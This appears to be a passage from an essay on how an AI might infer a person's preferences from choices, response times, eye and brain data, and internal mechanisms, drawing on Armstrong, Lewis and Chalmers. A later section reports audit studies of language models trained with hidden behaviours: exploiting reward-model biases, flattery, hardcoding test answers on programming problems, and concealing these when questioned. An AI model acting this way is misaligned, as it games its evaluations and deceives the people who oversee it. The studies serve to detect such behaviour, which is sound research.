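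An AI using this test needs to know that a stronger preference makes a person choose faster, and by the same rule for both options, but not how much faster. It also needs enough repeated choices to estimate the full distribution of response times. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the test always finds the correct preference if the noise is symmetric or if the person follows a standard drift-diffusion model. The Boltzmann model's noise is symmetric, so anyone who accepts that model can also use the test.

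If the noise is symmetric, response times can even reveal a preference between options that the person has never compared. Suppose Mara picks ginger over plain 75% of the time, and plain seems better to her in the moment the other 25%. By symmetry, ginger seems better by more than twice the average margin on another 25% of occasions, and those are her fastest ginger choices. The response time that separates the fastest third of her ginger choices (25 out of 75) from the rest is therefore the time she takes when the margin is exactly twice the average.

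If she picks ginger over chocolate 60% of the time, the time to use, by the same reasoning, is the one by which she has made two thirds of those ginger choices. Suppose this is 3 seconds, and the corresponding time for ginger over plain was 1.5 seconds. Her preference for ginger over plain is then stronger than her preference for ginger over chocolate, so she prefers chocolate to plain. Comparing average times could give the wrong answer. If the noise also has the same shape for every pair, the AI can predict how often she would choose chocolate over plain.

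Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that when the wording of a question changes the answer, the basic test might also show which wording leads to choices closer to the person's preferences.

All this depends on the link between speed and value, which data on a single pair of options can't test, because Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that any combination of choices and response times for two options fits some version of their model. The link is doubtful in Mara's case. If the lapse story is true, her hand may go to the open tin out of habit before she has thought about it. She would then produce the first pattern in the table, and the test would indicate that she prefers to eat. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulses might affect response times independently of the options' value. Their theorem removes the need to know the distribution of random noise, but it can't correct for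 a systematic weakness.

### Response times in reward learning

Since 2024, AI researchers have begun adding response times to the comparisons used to train reward models. These data are easy to collect because computers usually record when each answer arrives. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats a faster choice as a sign of a stronger preference. It cites earlier findings that reward models generalise better when they learn how strongly a person prefers an option as well as which option they prefer.

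Response times may matter more when an AI has to adapt to someone new. A language model can do this from a few examples of that person's choices in its prompt, without further training. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that choices alone can't make this work for every reward function the model might meet, and that adding response times removes this obstacle. The first table above shows why. As a preference gets stronger, the choice percentages flatten out near 100%, while the ratio of average choice to average time keeps growing in proportion to the preference. But to estimate that ratio, the method assumes that several people with identical reward functions answer each question. An AI serving only Mara would have to ask her the same question several times, and she might simply repeat an answer she remembered.

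*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) deals with datasets that pool answers from people who want different things. Suppose 70 people mildly prefer response A, by 0.5 each, and 30 people prefer response B, by 1.5 each. The total strength of preference is greater for B, by 45 to 35. But if everyone follows the drift-diffusion model, about 53% of their answers will favour A. The people who prefer B will tend to answer faster, which is a clue that they care more.

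Dividing the whole group's average answer by its average time, as one would for a single person, still gives a slight preference for A. Adding up preferences in this way assumes that a quick answer means the same thing in everyone, but some people answer quickly however strong their preference is.

How much of the theoretical gain remains in practice will depend on the task. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues expect that it will be hard to separate response time in their sense from the time people need to read the options or think through the consequences. Reading takes almost no time when someone chooses between two snacks, but it could take up most of the measured time when they choose between two long chatbot answers. A rater who clicked without reading either answer would look like someone with a very strong preference.

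### Eyes and brains

People's pupils widen when they find something difficult or arousing, and this response is hard to control. In *The case for mindful economics*, Camerer describes an experiment in which he, Wang and Spezio used pupil width to study deception. One player knew a fact that the other did not, and sent a message about it that could be false. The further the message was from the truth, the wider the sender's pupils became. Pupil width and where the sender was looking helped the researchers use the message to predict the true fact.

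Gaze direction also helped to explain why the pupils widened. A sender who felt guilty would be expected to look at what the other player stood to gain or lose, while one who found it hard to work out a good lie would have less reason to. Wang, Spezio and Camerer tentatively favoured difficulty over guilt as the explanation.

An AI might try this on Mara's morning resolution. In the liking story she doesn't mean it, so her pupils might be wider than when she is sincere. That would be evidence about which story is true, which her choices could not provide. But the experimenters knew the truth in their game and could check the signal against it, whereas nobody has an independent record of what Mara wants. The AI could calibrate on statements it can check, such as how many biscuits she bought, and assume that her eyes react the same way when she talks about her wishes. Even then, it would learn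 only whether she was sincere, not whether she was right about what she wants.

Researchers have mostly used brain activity to try to predict choices. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014) recorded brain responses to different prospects in participants who were not making any decision at the time. They built a model relating these responses to choices and used it to predict choices about new items. This method could be useful where there are no past choices to learn from, as with a product that nobody has sold yet.

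Camerer lists several related results. In a 2007 study by Knutson and colleagues, adding brain activity to people's stated preferences modestly improved predictions of what they would buy. Hsu, Camerer and colleagues used people's choices to estimate their ambiguity aversion, the reluctance to bet when the odds are unknown, and found that less averse people had less activity in a region just above the eyes. Extending the trend to zero activity, they predicted that patients with damage to this region would score 0.85 on their measure. The patients' own choices later gave 0.82. One close match could be partly luck, but the patients' choices had not been used to make the prediction.

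In all these studies, the researchers used choices to work out what the brain signals meant. The signals can therefore fill in parts of a person's policy that the AI has not observed, but they are misleading wherever the choices are. A scan of Mara looking at a closed tin might show that she would eat a biscuit if it were open, but that is true in both stories about her, so the scan would not help the AI tell which is right.

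### Whether such data bear on preference at all

Some economists reject this whole approach. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argue that economics is about choices, so evidence about brains cannot refute its theories. Econlib (2006) criticizes the essay but accepts the underlying reasoning that if two fields study different things, the results of one can't contradict the other, just as a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers.

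Camerer answers that excluding other data by definition isn't an argument, since "there is no debating a definition". *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because some of its content can't be revealed by any choice procedure.

The more substantial disagreement is about mistakes. American tourists in London often look the wrong way before crossing the road, and some are hit by cars. Gul and Pesendorfer say that standard economics can describe this without psychology. In their account, a "subjective constraint" may keep the tourist from using the strategy of crossing only when no car is coming. Camerer thinks this stretches the word "constraint", since nothing stops the tourist from turning his head. He prefers the psychologists' account, in which people follow a well-practised automatic response unless they make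 an effort to override it. This account predicts that tourists will improve with practice and do worse when tired or on the phone. The constraint predicts neither unless one adds further assumptions.

Camerer has the better explanation of how the tourist goes wrong. But we know that the tourist has gone wrong because we assume he doesn't want to be run over, and he would jump back if he saw the car. We don't know it from Camerer's explanation, and Camerer doesn't really claim otherwise. He writes that he has little to say about what behavioural economics means for judging people's welfare, and that judging a choice to be a mistake should preferably rest on the person's own choices.

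The difficulty is plainer where people disagree about what someone wants. In a study by Shiv and Fedorikhin, people who had to remember a seven-digit number were worse at resisting a tempting snack than people who had to remember two digits. Suppose Mara also eats more biscuits when her mind is busy. On the lapse story, restraint takes effort and serves what she really wants, so a busy mind leads her into error. On the liking story, restraint is for keeping up appearances, and a busy mind lets her do what she wanted all along. The experiment shows that mental load affects the choice, but not which choice is the mistake.

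In another of Camerer's examples, Sokol-Hessner and colleagues asked people to think like professional traders while choosing between gambles and sure amounts. Participants became less averse to losses, and their palms sweated less. Here too, the measurements can't show whether the exercise removed a bias or led people to give up a reasonable dislike of losing money.

The experiments support Camerer's claims that measuring the process can improve predictions and separate theories that fit the same choices. Such measurements can also help identify mistakes once someone has defined what counts as a mistake. If Mara told her AI to give less weight to choices she made when tired or distracted, it might use her pupil size and response times to help identify those choices.

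## Seeing the whole mechanism without labels

Response times and brain signals are traces of the process behind a person's choices. With white-box access, an AI would see the whole process, but it would have no indication of which parts are beliefs, which are preferences and which are neither.

### What the inside shows

Two calculators can give the same answers to every sum, one by working them out and the other by looking them up in a stored list. Only someone who opens them up can tell which is which. Similarly, Mara might take a biscuit because part of her brain predicts how it will taste and compares that with the alternatives, or because the sight of an open tin triggers the movement directly. A large enough collection of triggers could reproduce everything she does. An AI with white-box access can see which mechanism she has.

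Two people with exactly the same policy could have different mechanisms, from which the AI could conclude that they want different things. With only black-box access, it would have no grounds for treating them differently.

The AI can also see what information goes where. Component A becomes active when the tin is open and suppresses component B, which was active during Mara's morning resolution. If B is active only when someone is listening, that fits the liking story, in which she is saying the proper thing. If B is just as active when she is alone and planning the week's shopping, the lapse story looks more likely. The AI could also simulate her brain without the connection from A to B, and might find that she then leaves the biscuits alone.

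This is better evidence than anything in her behaviour, but the AI still has to interpret it, because the same signals could mean different things. B could be a wish to stop, a prediction that her doctor will scold her, or a rule she learned from her mother and never agreed with. When A suppresses B, it could be a temptation overriding a resolution or a real wish overriding a worry.

### From behaviour to mechanism, and from mechanism to labels

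In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong describes two gaps. Many mechanisms fit the same behaviour, and many labellings fit the same mechanism. He thinks a preference for simplicity is very effective at bridging the gap between behaviour and mechanism but can't bridge the gap between mechanism and labels.

Parts that do nothing make the description of a mechanism longer without improving any prediction, so a preference for short descriptions removes them.

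The simplest mechanism that would produce a person's behavior may not be the real one. If evolution left a lot of duplication in Mara's brain, the shortest program that behaves like her would be simpler than the mechanism she actually has. An AI with white-box access can observe that mechanism directly instead of guessing.

Every candidate labelling describes the same brain and gives the same predictions about what each neuron will do next, so we can't use those predictions to choose between labellings. The labellings differ only in how long they take to write down, and the sensible ones are not the shortest.

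### Swapped labels and swollen modules

In Armstrong's diagram of an agent, the "beliefs" and "preferences" modules both take in observations and send signals to the "action selector". He erases the labels and puts them back in other ways. If labels are only words, he can call a module "Tuna", so he adds the requirement that the wiring stay the same. This rules out "Tuna", but "beliefs" and "preferences" can still be swapped.

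Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70. Under such a swap of labels, the thermostat believes the room is at 70 degrees and wants it to be at 60, and its action selector turns on the heating whenever it thinks the room is too warm. The wiring and the behaviour are unchanged. We reject the swapped version because the state labelled a belief doesn't change when the room warms up. But our knowledge that a belief should respond to such a change isn't in the wiring diagram.

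The diagram also doesn't specify how large each module is. An investigator could apply the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" to just a pair of wires that carry signals from Mara's eyes, and call the rest of her brain the action selector. Under this labelling, she would want nothing in particular, and her brain would only turn sights into movements. Armstrong notes that this is almost exactly the indifferent planner from his work with Mindermann. If the investigator instead labels nearly all of her brain "preferences" and only a small part the action selector, the result is the greedy or the anti-greedy decomposition. White-box access therefore doesn't rule out the degenerate decompositions, because each corresponds to a way of drawing boundaries on a real brain.

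Choosing the simplest labelling tends to favour wrong ones. Suppose Mara's brain had only 1,000 parts, each labelled "beliefs", "preferences" or "action selector". An arbitrary labelling would take about 1,585 bits to write down, because each choice among three labels takes log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits. Swapping "beliefs" and "preferences" throughout would not change that number. A labelling that names two wires and calls everything else the action selector would take only a few dozen bits. A sensible labelling would follow some pattern, so it would be shorter than an arbitrary one, but it would still have to specify where each module ends and the next begins.

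### Preferences as something onlookers compute

The reader who made the software comparison objected that preferences might be something only onlookers compute. Armstrong thought they could still be a natural way to divide up the mechanism. Another reader answered that every model is in some onlooker's head, including the decision about where a black box begins and ends, so this isn't a special problem for preferences.

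That answer is correct but incomplete, because some things onlookers compute are better grounded than others. Temperature, for example, is well grounded, even though no single molecule has one and physicists work it out from the motion of many. According to *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott, 2023), the philosopher David Lewis thought of beliefs and desires in a similar way. On his view, their contents are indices that we assign to brain states to keep track of what causes those states and what they cause, much as we assign numbers to temperatures. If Lewis is right, Mara's preferences could be something only onlookers compute and still be facts about her.

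Some things were hotter than others before anyone had a thermometer, and any temperature scale has to preserve that order. For preferences, the order to preserve is what Mara would rather have, but how to read that order off her neurons is exactly what we don't know. Onlookers can equally well compute a function under which she hates everything she does. The reader's doubt therefore doesn't close the gap between mechanism and labels. The AI now has to find the right function of the parts instead of the right part, and it has more candidates to choose from.

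Lewis would not have been surprised if no module turned out to contain preferences. Elliott reports that Lewis often treated a person's whole system of beliefs and desires as the basic unit, because little can be learned from common sense about how it divides into smaller states. Structured white-box access might then mean knowing how to read the brain as a whole, without a separate part for each kind of state.

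### Whether the natural boundaries mark preferences out

With white-box access, the AI could try applying the hockey commenter's point about modules. If the neurons in one region connect mostly to one another, the AI could treat that region as a module without human advice, and one such module might contain Mara's preferences.

Armstrong doubts that the simplest division would pick out preferences. He points out that humans find some divisions easy because they already have a theory of mind, which an AI may lack. But he also thinks that an AI that could easily work out preferences, theory of mind or any of the related notions could easily work out the rest.

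Real boundaries between modules would let an AI reject a labelling that calls nearly the whole brain an action selector, because that labelling ignores them. They would not help with the swap, because swapped labels fit the same modules equally well. A module might also combine preferences with other things. One that controlled eating could include hunger, memories of taste and a habit of reaching for the tin.

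Some evidence comes from a 2024 study, described by Chalmers, of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expressed the model's internal activity as a combination of features, with only about 100 of its 34 million features active at a time. Just under half of the features seemed to have a meaning that people could recognise. One corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model's responses kept mentioning the bridge.

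The autoencoder found these features without being told what to look for, and most of the recognisable ones seem to be concepts. Chalmers stresses that this is far from knowing a system's goals. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or one not to. Another feature was active when the model was being sycophantic, but it may reflect a tendency to flatter rather than a goal of flattering. Similarly, a component that is active whenever Mara eats a biscuit may reflect a tendency to eat biscuits rather than a goal of eating them. The autoencoder result shows that an AI could find a very useful way to divide up a system that leaves out its goals. It doesn't show that goals have no natural boundaries, because it comes from one method applied to one model.

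### How physical facts could fix what someone wants

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined knowing everything physical about a man called Karl, including every particle in his body, his whole physical history and how each event depends on others, and having to work out from this what he believes, desires and means. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine these other facts, not to propose a method for finding out about real people. He assumed that they do determine them, so two physically identical Karls could not want different things. Donald Davidson, who had posed the problem a year earlier, allowed only facts about behaviour. In the terms used here, Davidson's interpreter has black-box access and Lewis's has more than white-box access.

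Lewis answers that "belief" and "desire" get their meaning from a common-sense theory of persons, which consists of platitudes about how these states relate to one another, to the senses and to behaviour. Karl's desires are whatever best fits that theory. Two of Lewis's six principles matter most for preferences. The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, it should be a good thing, according to those beliefs and desires, for his arm to go up. The Principle of Charity requires him to believe and desire what he ought to, with allowances for his evidence and upbringing. Lewis accepts that this means what Karl ought to desire in our opinion, since the alternative is to use an opinion we don't hold.

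These principles handle the strangest labellings well. If Mara hates everything she does, she has no good reason to do any of it, and if she wants nothing, she has no reasons at all. If she always wants to do exactly what she does, every act is perfectly rational, but Charity counts against such odd desires.

The liking story and the lapse story are harder to separate. Rationalization favours the liking story, which gives Mara a good reason to eat in the evening. Her morning remarks favour the lapse story, but only if people normally say what they want. Lewis has a principle that people's beliefs normally show in what they are disposed to say. He thought there should be a matching principle for desires, but couldn't quite see how to state it. Charity could favour either story, depending on what the interpreter thinks of biscuits. Elliott emphasises that Lewis asked only for near-enough rationality,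 so the theory allows some lapses but doesn't specify how many.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) describes a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. In one faulty calculator, this state has the wrong effects. Lewis says the state still stores that number, because that is what it usually does in calculators of this kind. A state of Karl's brain could likewise be a desire for fame because of what it does in most people, even if it does something else in him.

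An AI could use this idea by comparing Mara's brain with many others. If a component like B usually leads people to give up what they said they would, then B could count as a wish to stop in Mara too, even though it always fails when a tin is open. But brains would have to be similar enough to compare, and Lewis concedes that they might differ so much that Karl is the only actual member of his kind. The AI would also have to choose which kind of people to compare Mara with, because B might do one thing in people generally and another in people who keep biscuits at home.

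If several interpretations tie for best, Lewis accepts that Karl's desires are partly indeterminate. One could then ascribe to him only what the interpretations agree on or, "more daringly", everything that any of them ascribes. If the two stories about Mara tied, the first option would leave open whether she wants to stop, and the second would say she wants both to stop and to carry on. Neither would help an AI decide whether to lock the tin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a stronger thesis, that there can never be one uniquely correct way to determine what someone means and believes.

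Lewis thinks the physical facts settle what a person wants, and Armstrong thinks observation can't supply the labels. These views are more compatible than they seem, because Lewis's interpreter has the common-sense theory as well as the physical facts. An AI that knew every physical fact about Mara but lacked the theory would be in the position Armstrong describes. The remaining dispute is whether the principles merely spell out what "desire" means, as Lewis holds, or are substantive assumptions that someone has to supply. The principle of charity supports Armstrong, because it builds the interpreter's own values into the result.

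### Why beliefs are easier to find than goals

Chalmers asks Lewis's question about AI systems, where investigators can come close to the complete knowledge Lewis could only imagine. He proposes a "thought logging" system that would take in the facts about an AI's algorithm and list its beliefs, goals and similar states over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, then the move. He expects such a system to take decades to develop.

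Existing methods do better with beliefs than with goals. In one study that Chalmers describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello. They also trained a probe, a simple program that reads the network's internal activity, and it could tell whether a given square held a black piece. When they changed the activity to the pattern for a white piece, the network made moves that suited a white piece on that square. The pattern therefore carried information about the board, and the network used it to choose moves, which is good evidence that the pattern works like a belief.

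To train the probe, the researchers needed to know what was on the board. An AI could train a similar probe on Mara by opening and closing the tin and recording her brain each time. It could also fool her occasionally, to check that the probe tracked what she believed rather than what was true. But a probe for whether she wants to stop eating biscuits would need examples in which the AI already knew the answer, and it could not get those by changing things in the kitchen. Chalmers notes more generally that probing does not obviously extend to goals without independent information about them.

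The alternative is to look at what a state does. Roughly, a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring about that outcome if its beliefs were true. Mara eats biscuits in the evening, but in the morning she might ask someone to hide the tin. The rule gives her a desire in each case and doesn't determine which should prevail. Chalmers acknowledges that theories of this kind often leave a lot indeterminate.

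### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard methods from brain research on a system that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped the connections between all 3,510 of its transistors, accurately enough to simulate it running video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and recorded every transistor while each game started up.

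"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first tested a simulated chip running three video games by removing one transistor at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The rest mattered to only some of the games. A researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was dedicated to that game. In fact, these transistors take part in simple operations, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game.

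Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though they had no direct role in setting it. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although physically there is only one. A test of which regions influence one another found some real connections and missed others. The most successful method looked for patterns across all the transistors at once and picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. Even this revealed little about how the chip processes information.

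The "Donkey Kong transistor" is the most relevant result here because the label is wrong even though it is based on a real causal effect. If removing a component stopped Mara from eating biscuits, the component could be her liking for them, but it could also be part of how she recognises tins.

Jonas and Kording say they applied these methods naively, and that removing transistors would have revealed more if they could have made the chip perform one operation at a time. They also think anyone who guessed the right structure could test it fairly easily. For instance, a person who understood binary arithmetic might be able to look for a circuit that adds. Their experiment suggests that investigators need a good idea of what they are looking for, not that complete wiring diagrams are useless. For preferences, that means having some account of what a preference does.

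The paper also mentions a test of understanding from biology, whether someone can repair a broken system. A chip that won't start a game is clearly broken, but the two stories disagree about whether Mara's brain has gone wrong when she takes an evening biscuit.

### Looking for hidden aims in language models

Language models allow a closer test, since researchers can train one to have a hidden aim and then see whether others find it. In 2025, a study led by Anthropic gave four teams different kinds of access to such a model, which had learned to exploit 52 biases in the programs that score AI responses. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the teams found the hidden aim. Four teams are too few to show how much the access mattered, and the test can't be repeated with people who already know the answer.

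AuditBench replaces the teams with an AI investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, that can search repeatedly with different tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The investigator questioned a model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

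| What the investigator could use | Share of searches that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus choosing how the model's answers begin | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus having the model continue pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus shifting the model's internal activity toward "honesty" | 22.3% |

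The middle three rows show black-box tools used with a helper model that wrote many varied prompts for the investigator. Without the helper, these tools did no better than ordinary conversation. Tools for looking inside the model raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the investigator slightly worse on the models with the more effective training against confession.

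For the "honesty" tool, the researchers used examples of honest and dishonest answers to find a pattern of internal activity that distinguished the two, and added that pattern to the models' activity. The models then often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted its time on them. The pattern evidently wasn't honesty, or wasn't only honesty, even though it distinguished honest answers from dishonest ones.

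In other cases the investigator had good internal evidence but failed to work out what it meant. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the hard part is thinking of the right hypothesis, since checking one is easy, much as Jonas and Kording found with the chip. They expect better investigators to make better use of such tools, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available by late 2026.

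Looking inside the model did sometimes help a great deal. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator noticed this in 1 of 16 searches using conversation alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with the best black-box tools. The autoencoder pointed the investigator toward questions about AI policy, which helped it choose situations to test and learn more about how the model behaves.

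In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared a model before and after its final training without looking inside the model. They used only the scores that each version gave to every possible next word. A model trained on documents about baking cakes may give the word "cake" a higher score even in text about something else. On a model with implanted biases, the method found words related to about a third of the biases in a single pass. It also identified the subject of a model's training better than a method that compared internal activity.

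All of this research is about finding behaviours, which is easier than working out what causes them. One AuditBench model agreed with users even when they were wrong. An investigator could describe that behaviour correctly without deciding whether the model wanted to please people or trusted them too much. An AI serving a person would need to make that kind of distinction.

### From chips and models to people

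Nobody can examine a living person's brain as these researchers examined chips and language models. In 2024, scientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A diagram of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex followed in 2025. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A wiring diagram also contains much less information than an emulation, which is a simulation detailed enough to behave as the original would. Researchers could simulate the chip from its diagram because engineers know exactly what a transistor does. Jonas and Kording pointed out in 2017 that neuroscientists had no way to find out the same about every neuron in a wiring diagram.

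Better maps would give an AI more of what Armstrong calls white-box access, but the experiments suggest it would then face problems that more data can't solve. The chip should have been easier to understand than a brain because it has one kind of component, no randomness and far fewer parts. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from chips to brains, but they see little reason to expect their methods to work better on a brain.

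The language models were also easy cases in some respects. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow training on one behaviour may leave clearer traces than an aim that develops gradually, as most human aims do. Some of the best methods also can't be used on people. The AI can't compare Mara with a copy of her from before she acquired her tastes, or make her begin an answer with words it chooses.

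The largest difference is that the researchers knew what they had put into each model, and the engineers knew what each part of the chip was for, so they could recognise a false confession or a Donkey Kong transistor as a mistake. If an AI labelled component B as Mara's wish to stop eating biscuits, it would have no designer's record to check the label against.

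## Labelling the mechanism: theory of mind and normative assumptions

An AI with a complete map of Mara's brain could predict everything she does and still not know how to label component B, which is active when she resolves to give up biscuits. To label B a preference, the AI needs some idea of what preferences are like, and more detail in the map won't provide one.

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong generalises normative assumptions, which concern values and mistakes, to structural assumptions, which can also concern beliefs or any other labelled part. Structural assumptions range from nearly trivial claims about wiring to detailed claims about humans.

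### What each assumption rules out

| Assumption | Readings of Mara that it removes | Readings that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and preferences take in observations and feed the action selector | Her "preferences" are the part that controls digestion | Beliefs and preferences are swapped, or each is a single wire and the rest of her brain is the action selector |
| Preferences change more slowly than beliefs | Both of those | She wants the opposite of whatever she pursues |
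| People mostly act in ways that get them what they want | She hates everything she does | The liking story and the lapse story |
| A red face and shouting are signs of anger | She doesn't care either way, if the biscuits make her shout | Either story, depending on what she is angry about |
| Mara's evening biscuit is a mistake | The liking story | The lapse story |

Armstrong suggests the assumption about speed to improve on wiring alone. The part of Mara's brain that registers an open tin changes within a second, so it can't be her preferences, and neither can a wire that carries signals from her eyes. But a strict version would fail, because Mara's hunger comes and goes within an hour, while her belief that biscuits contain sugar hasn't changed since childhood. An ideal agent's preferences wouldn't respond to observations at all, but people's do. Armstrong also wants the assumptions to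 be loose enough that the method doesn't fail because of one stray neuron or some memory shared by two modules.

Assumptions about emotion draw on facts about human beings. Suppose the AI sees Mara alone one morning, red in the face and shouting at an empty tin. She is angry, so she cares about something here, but she may be angry that she ate the biscuits, as the lapse story suggests, or angry that there are none left. To decide which, the AI needs further assumptions about what makes people angry. Another of Armstrong's examples is the assumption that sudden changes in preferences come with large personal crises. If Mara gave up biscuits overnight and nothing else in her life had changed, an AI that assumed this would look for a new belief, perhaps something her doctor had told her.

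The assumption in the last row settles the matter only because someone has already decided the answer. A useful assumption has to separate the two stories even for people the AI has never met. Armstrong, who doesn't draw a sharp line between structure and meaning, expects the number of plausible labellings to fall sharply as restrictions accumulate, until only something that is clearly a preference fits the description.

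### Telling a bias from a taste

Armstrong's *Three anchorings* starts with anchoring, the effect that made people's prices follow their social security numbers. Almost everyone calls this a bias, and nobody argues that people value prices close to numbers they have just heard. If one batch of chocolates is delicious and another disgusting, people will pay more for the delicious one, and almost everyone would call that a preference. A rude seller is harder to classify. Armstrong hasn't run the experiment, but he is confident that people would pay a very rude seller less. He expects people to disagree about whether this is a bias, because rudeness doesn't affect the chocolate but may be a good reason not to buy it.

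In each case, changing one detail changes the price, so the prices don't show which effects are biases. *Anchoring vs Taste* looks for the difference between bias and taste inside a simplified agent that watches a film before pricing a chocolate bar. In one film, someone spins a wheel that lands on £0.01 or £100. In another, someone eats the bar, revealing whether it contains nuts. The agent will pay £1 after seeing the low number or the bar without nuts, and £3 after seeing the high number or the bar with nuts.

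The news about nuts goes into the agent's model of the bar and then to the part that sets the price. The number on the wheel affects the price without passing through the model. Armstrong therefore counts the wheel's effect as a bias and the nuts' effect as probably a preference. *Anchoring vs Taste* also describes an agent that behaves identically, but in which the number passes through the model and the news about nuts bypasses it. By the same rule, the nuts' effect is a bias in that agent and the wheel's effect is a preference. Armstrong accepts this conclusion, though he wouldn't call that agent human.

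This rule uses white-box access to give different labels to agents that no behavioural test could separate. An AI applying it to Mara would count the open tin's effect as a preference if the tin changes what she expects, for example because she now knows she won't have to look for the key. It would count the effect as a bias if the sight of the tin moves her hand without changing her expectations. But a craving might work by making the biscuits seem more delicious than they will be. It would then affect her through her model of the biscuits, as the nuts did, and would count as a preference under the rule.

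A label also has to specify which effect it covers. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* considers people who bid more for milk chocolate when someone describes it as sweet and less for dark chocolate when someone describes it as sour. Suppose a person values both bars at £2 and each word shifts her bid by 50p. She will bid £2.50 for the milk chocolate and £1.50 for the dark, the same as someone who ignores the words and values the bars at those amounts. A third person might enjoy chocolate more when it comes with a pleasant description. An AI that labelled the description a bias for all three would be right only about the first.

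### Borrowing people's own assumptions

People seldom state such assumptions, yet they often work out what others want. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong discusses a poker game in which Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want money and expect to win, or she may be attracted to Bob and so want to lose to him. A friend could soon tell which from how she responds when Bob flirts, what she confesses in private and what she does after peeking at his cards.

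This everyday success seems to contradict the proof that behaviour cannot identify preferences, but in *Is my result wrong?* Armstrong concludes that both are genuine. He argues that the friend already assumes a great deal, such as that people tell the truth to those closest to them. Without such assumptions, Alice could long for Bob yet act in every situation exactly as a lover of money would. That Alice would not be human according to our models of what humans are like. Armstrong thinks it is a good idea for people to rely on intuition when predicting other people, but that the proof matters more to someone programming an AI that could transform the world in strange ways.

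Armstrong calls learning people's values "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because people make such similar assumptions about one another. They often agree, for instance, that someone is angry or that drink impairs judgement. He therefore proposes to extract these assumptions and give them to the AI, so that nobody has to derive them from first principles.

A reader objected that this only moves the problem, because whatever Mara's sister does in her head to work out what Mara wants is as hard to identify as Mara's own preferences. Armstrong agreed that it is no easier, but he considers neither task insoluble. A method for reading people would also be more useful in practice, because an AI could apply it to anyone, whereas it could infer little about Mara's neighbour from what Mara wants.

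The same reader would reject any AI that acted on people's current judgements of one another, because those judgements can rest on bad information or muddled thinking. Armstrong asked what it would mean for someone to "actually" have other values. The discussion also includes the bolder claim that how people read each other is part of the definition of human values.

But Mara's whole family might misread her in the same way. An AI that learned from them would misread her too, and calling that an error requires a standard other than how people read each other.

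Shared assumptions may also be specific to humans. *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* argues that the way we read motives depends on human evolution and doesn't follow from logic. Armstrong expects that we and an alien race would misjudge each other's motives no matter how much information either side had.

*How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* describes an alien who notices that people say different things in public and in private, and when emotional and when calm. Her own species is sincere in public and under strong emotion, so she concludes that humans are too. She finds plenty of support for this, because people who praise the powerful in public and mock them in private still serve them, which matches the praise. If we calmly take her aside to correct her, she discounts what we say because we are calm and in private. She would dismiss Mara's quiet remarks at breakfast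 for the same reason.

One reader didn't accept that calm, private speech is more sincere, because some people use excitement to express what they would otherwise hold back. This weakens both the example and the claim that people's assumptions agree. Another reader suggested finding facts that people have a motive to lie about and checking whether their public or private statements are more accurate. That would test honesty about facts, but nobody can check a wish in the same way.

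A third reader argued that since he knows his own preferences, a perfect simulation of his brain must contain that information. Armstrong replied that someone still has to point out where in the brain it is. He does think access to the brain makes the task easier. If someone can label one part as a pleasure centre and another as involved in retrieving memories, the AI will probably need fewer labels overall.

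### An optimistic and a pessimistic scenario

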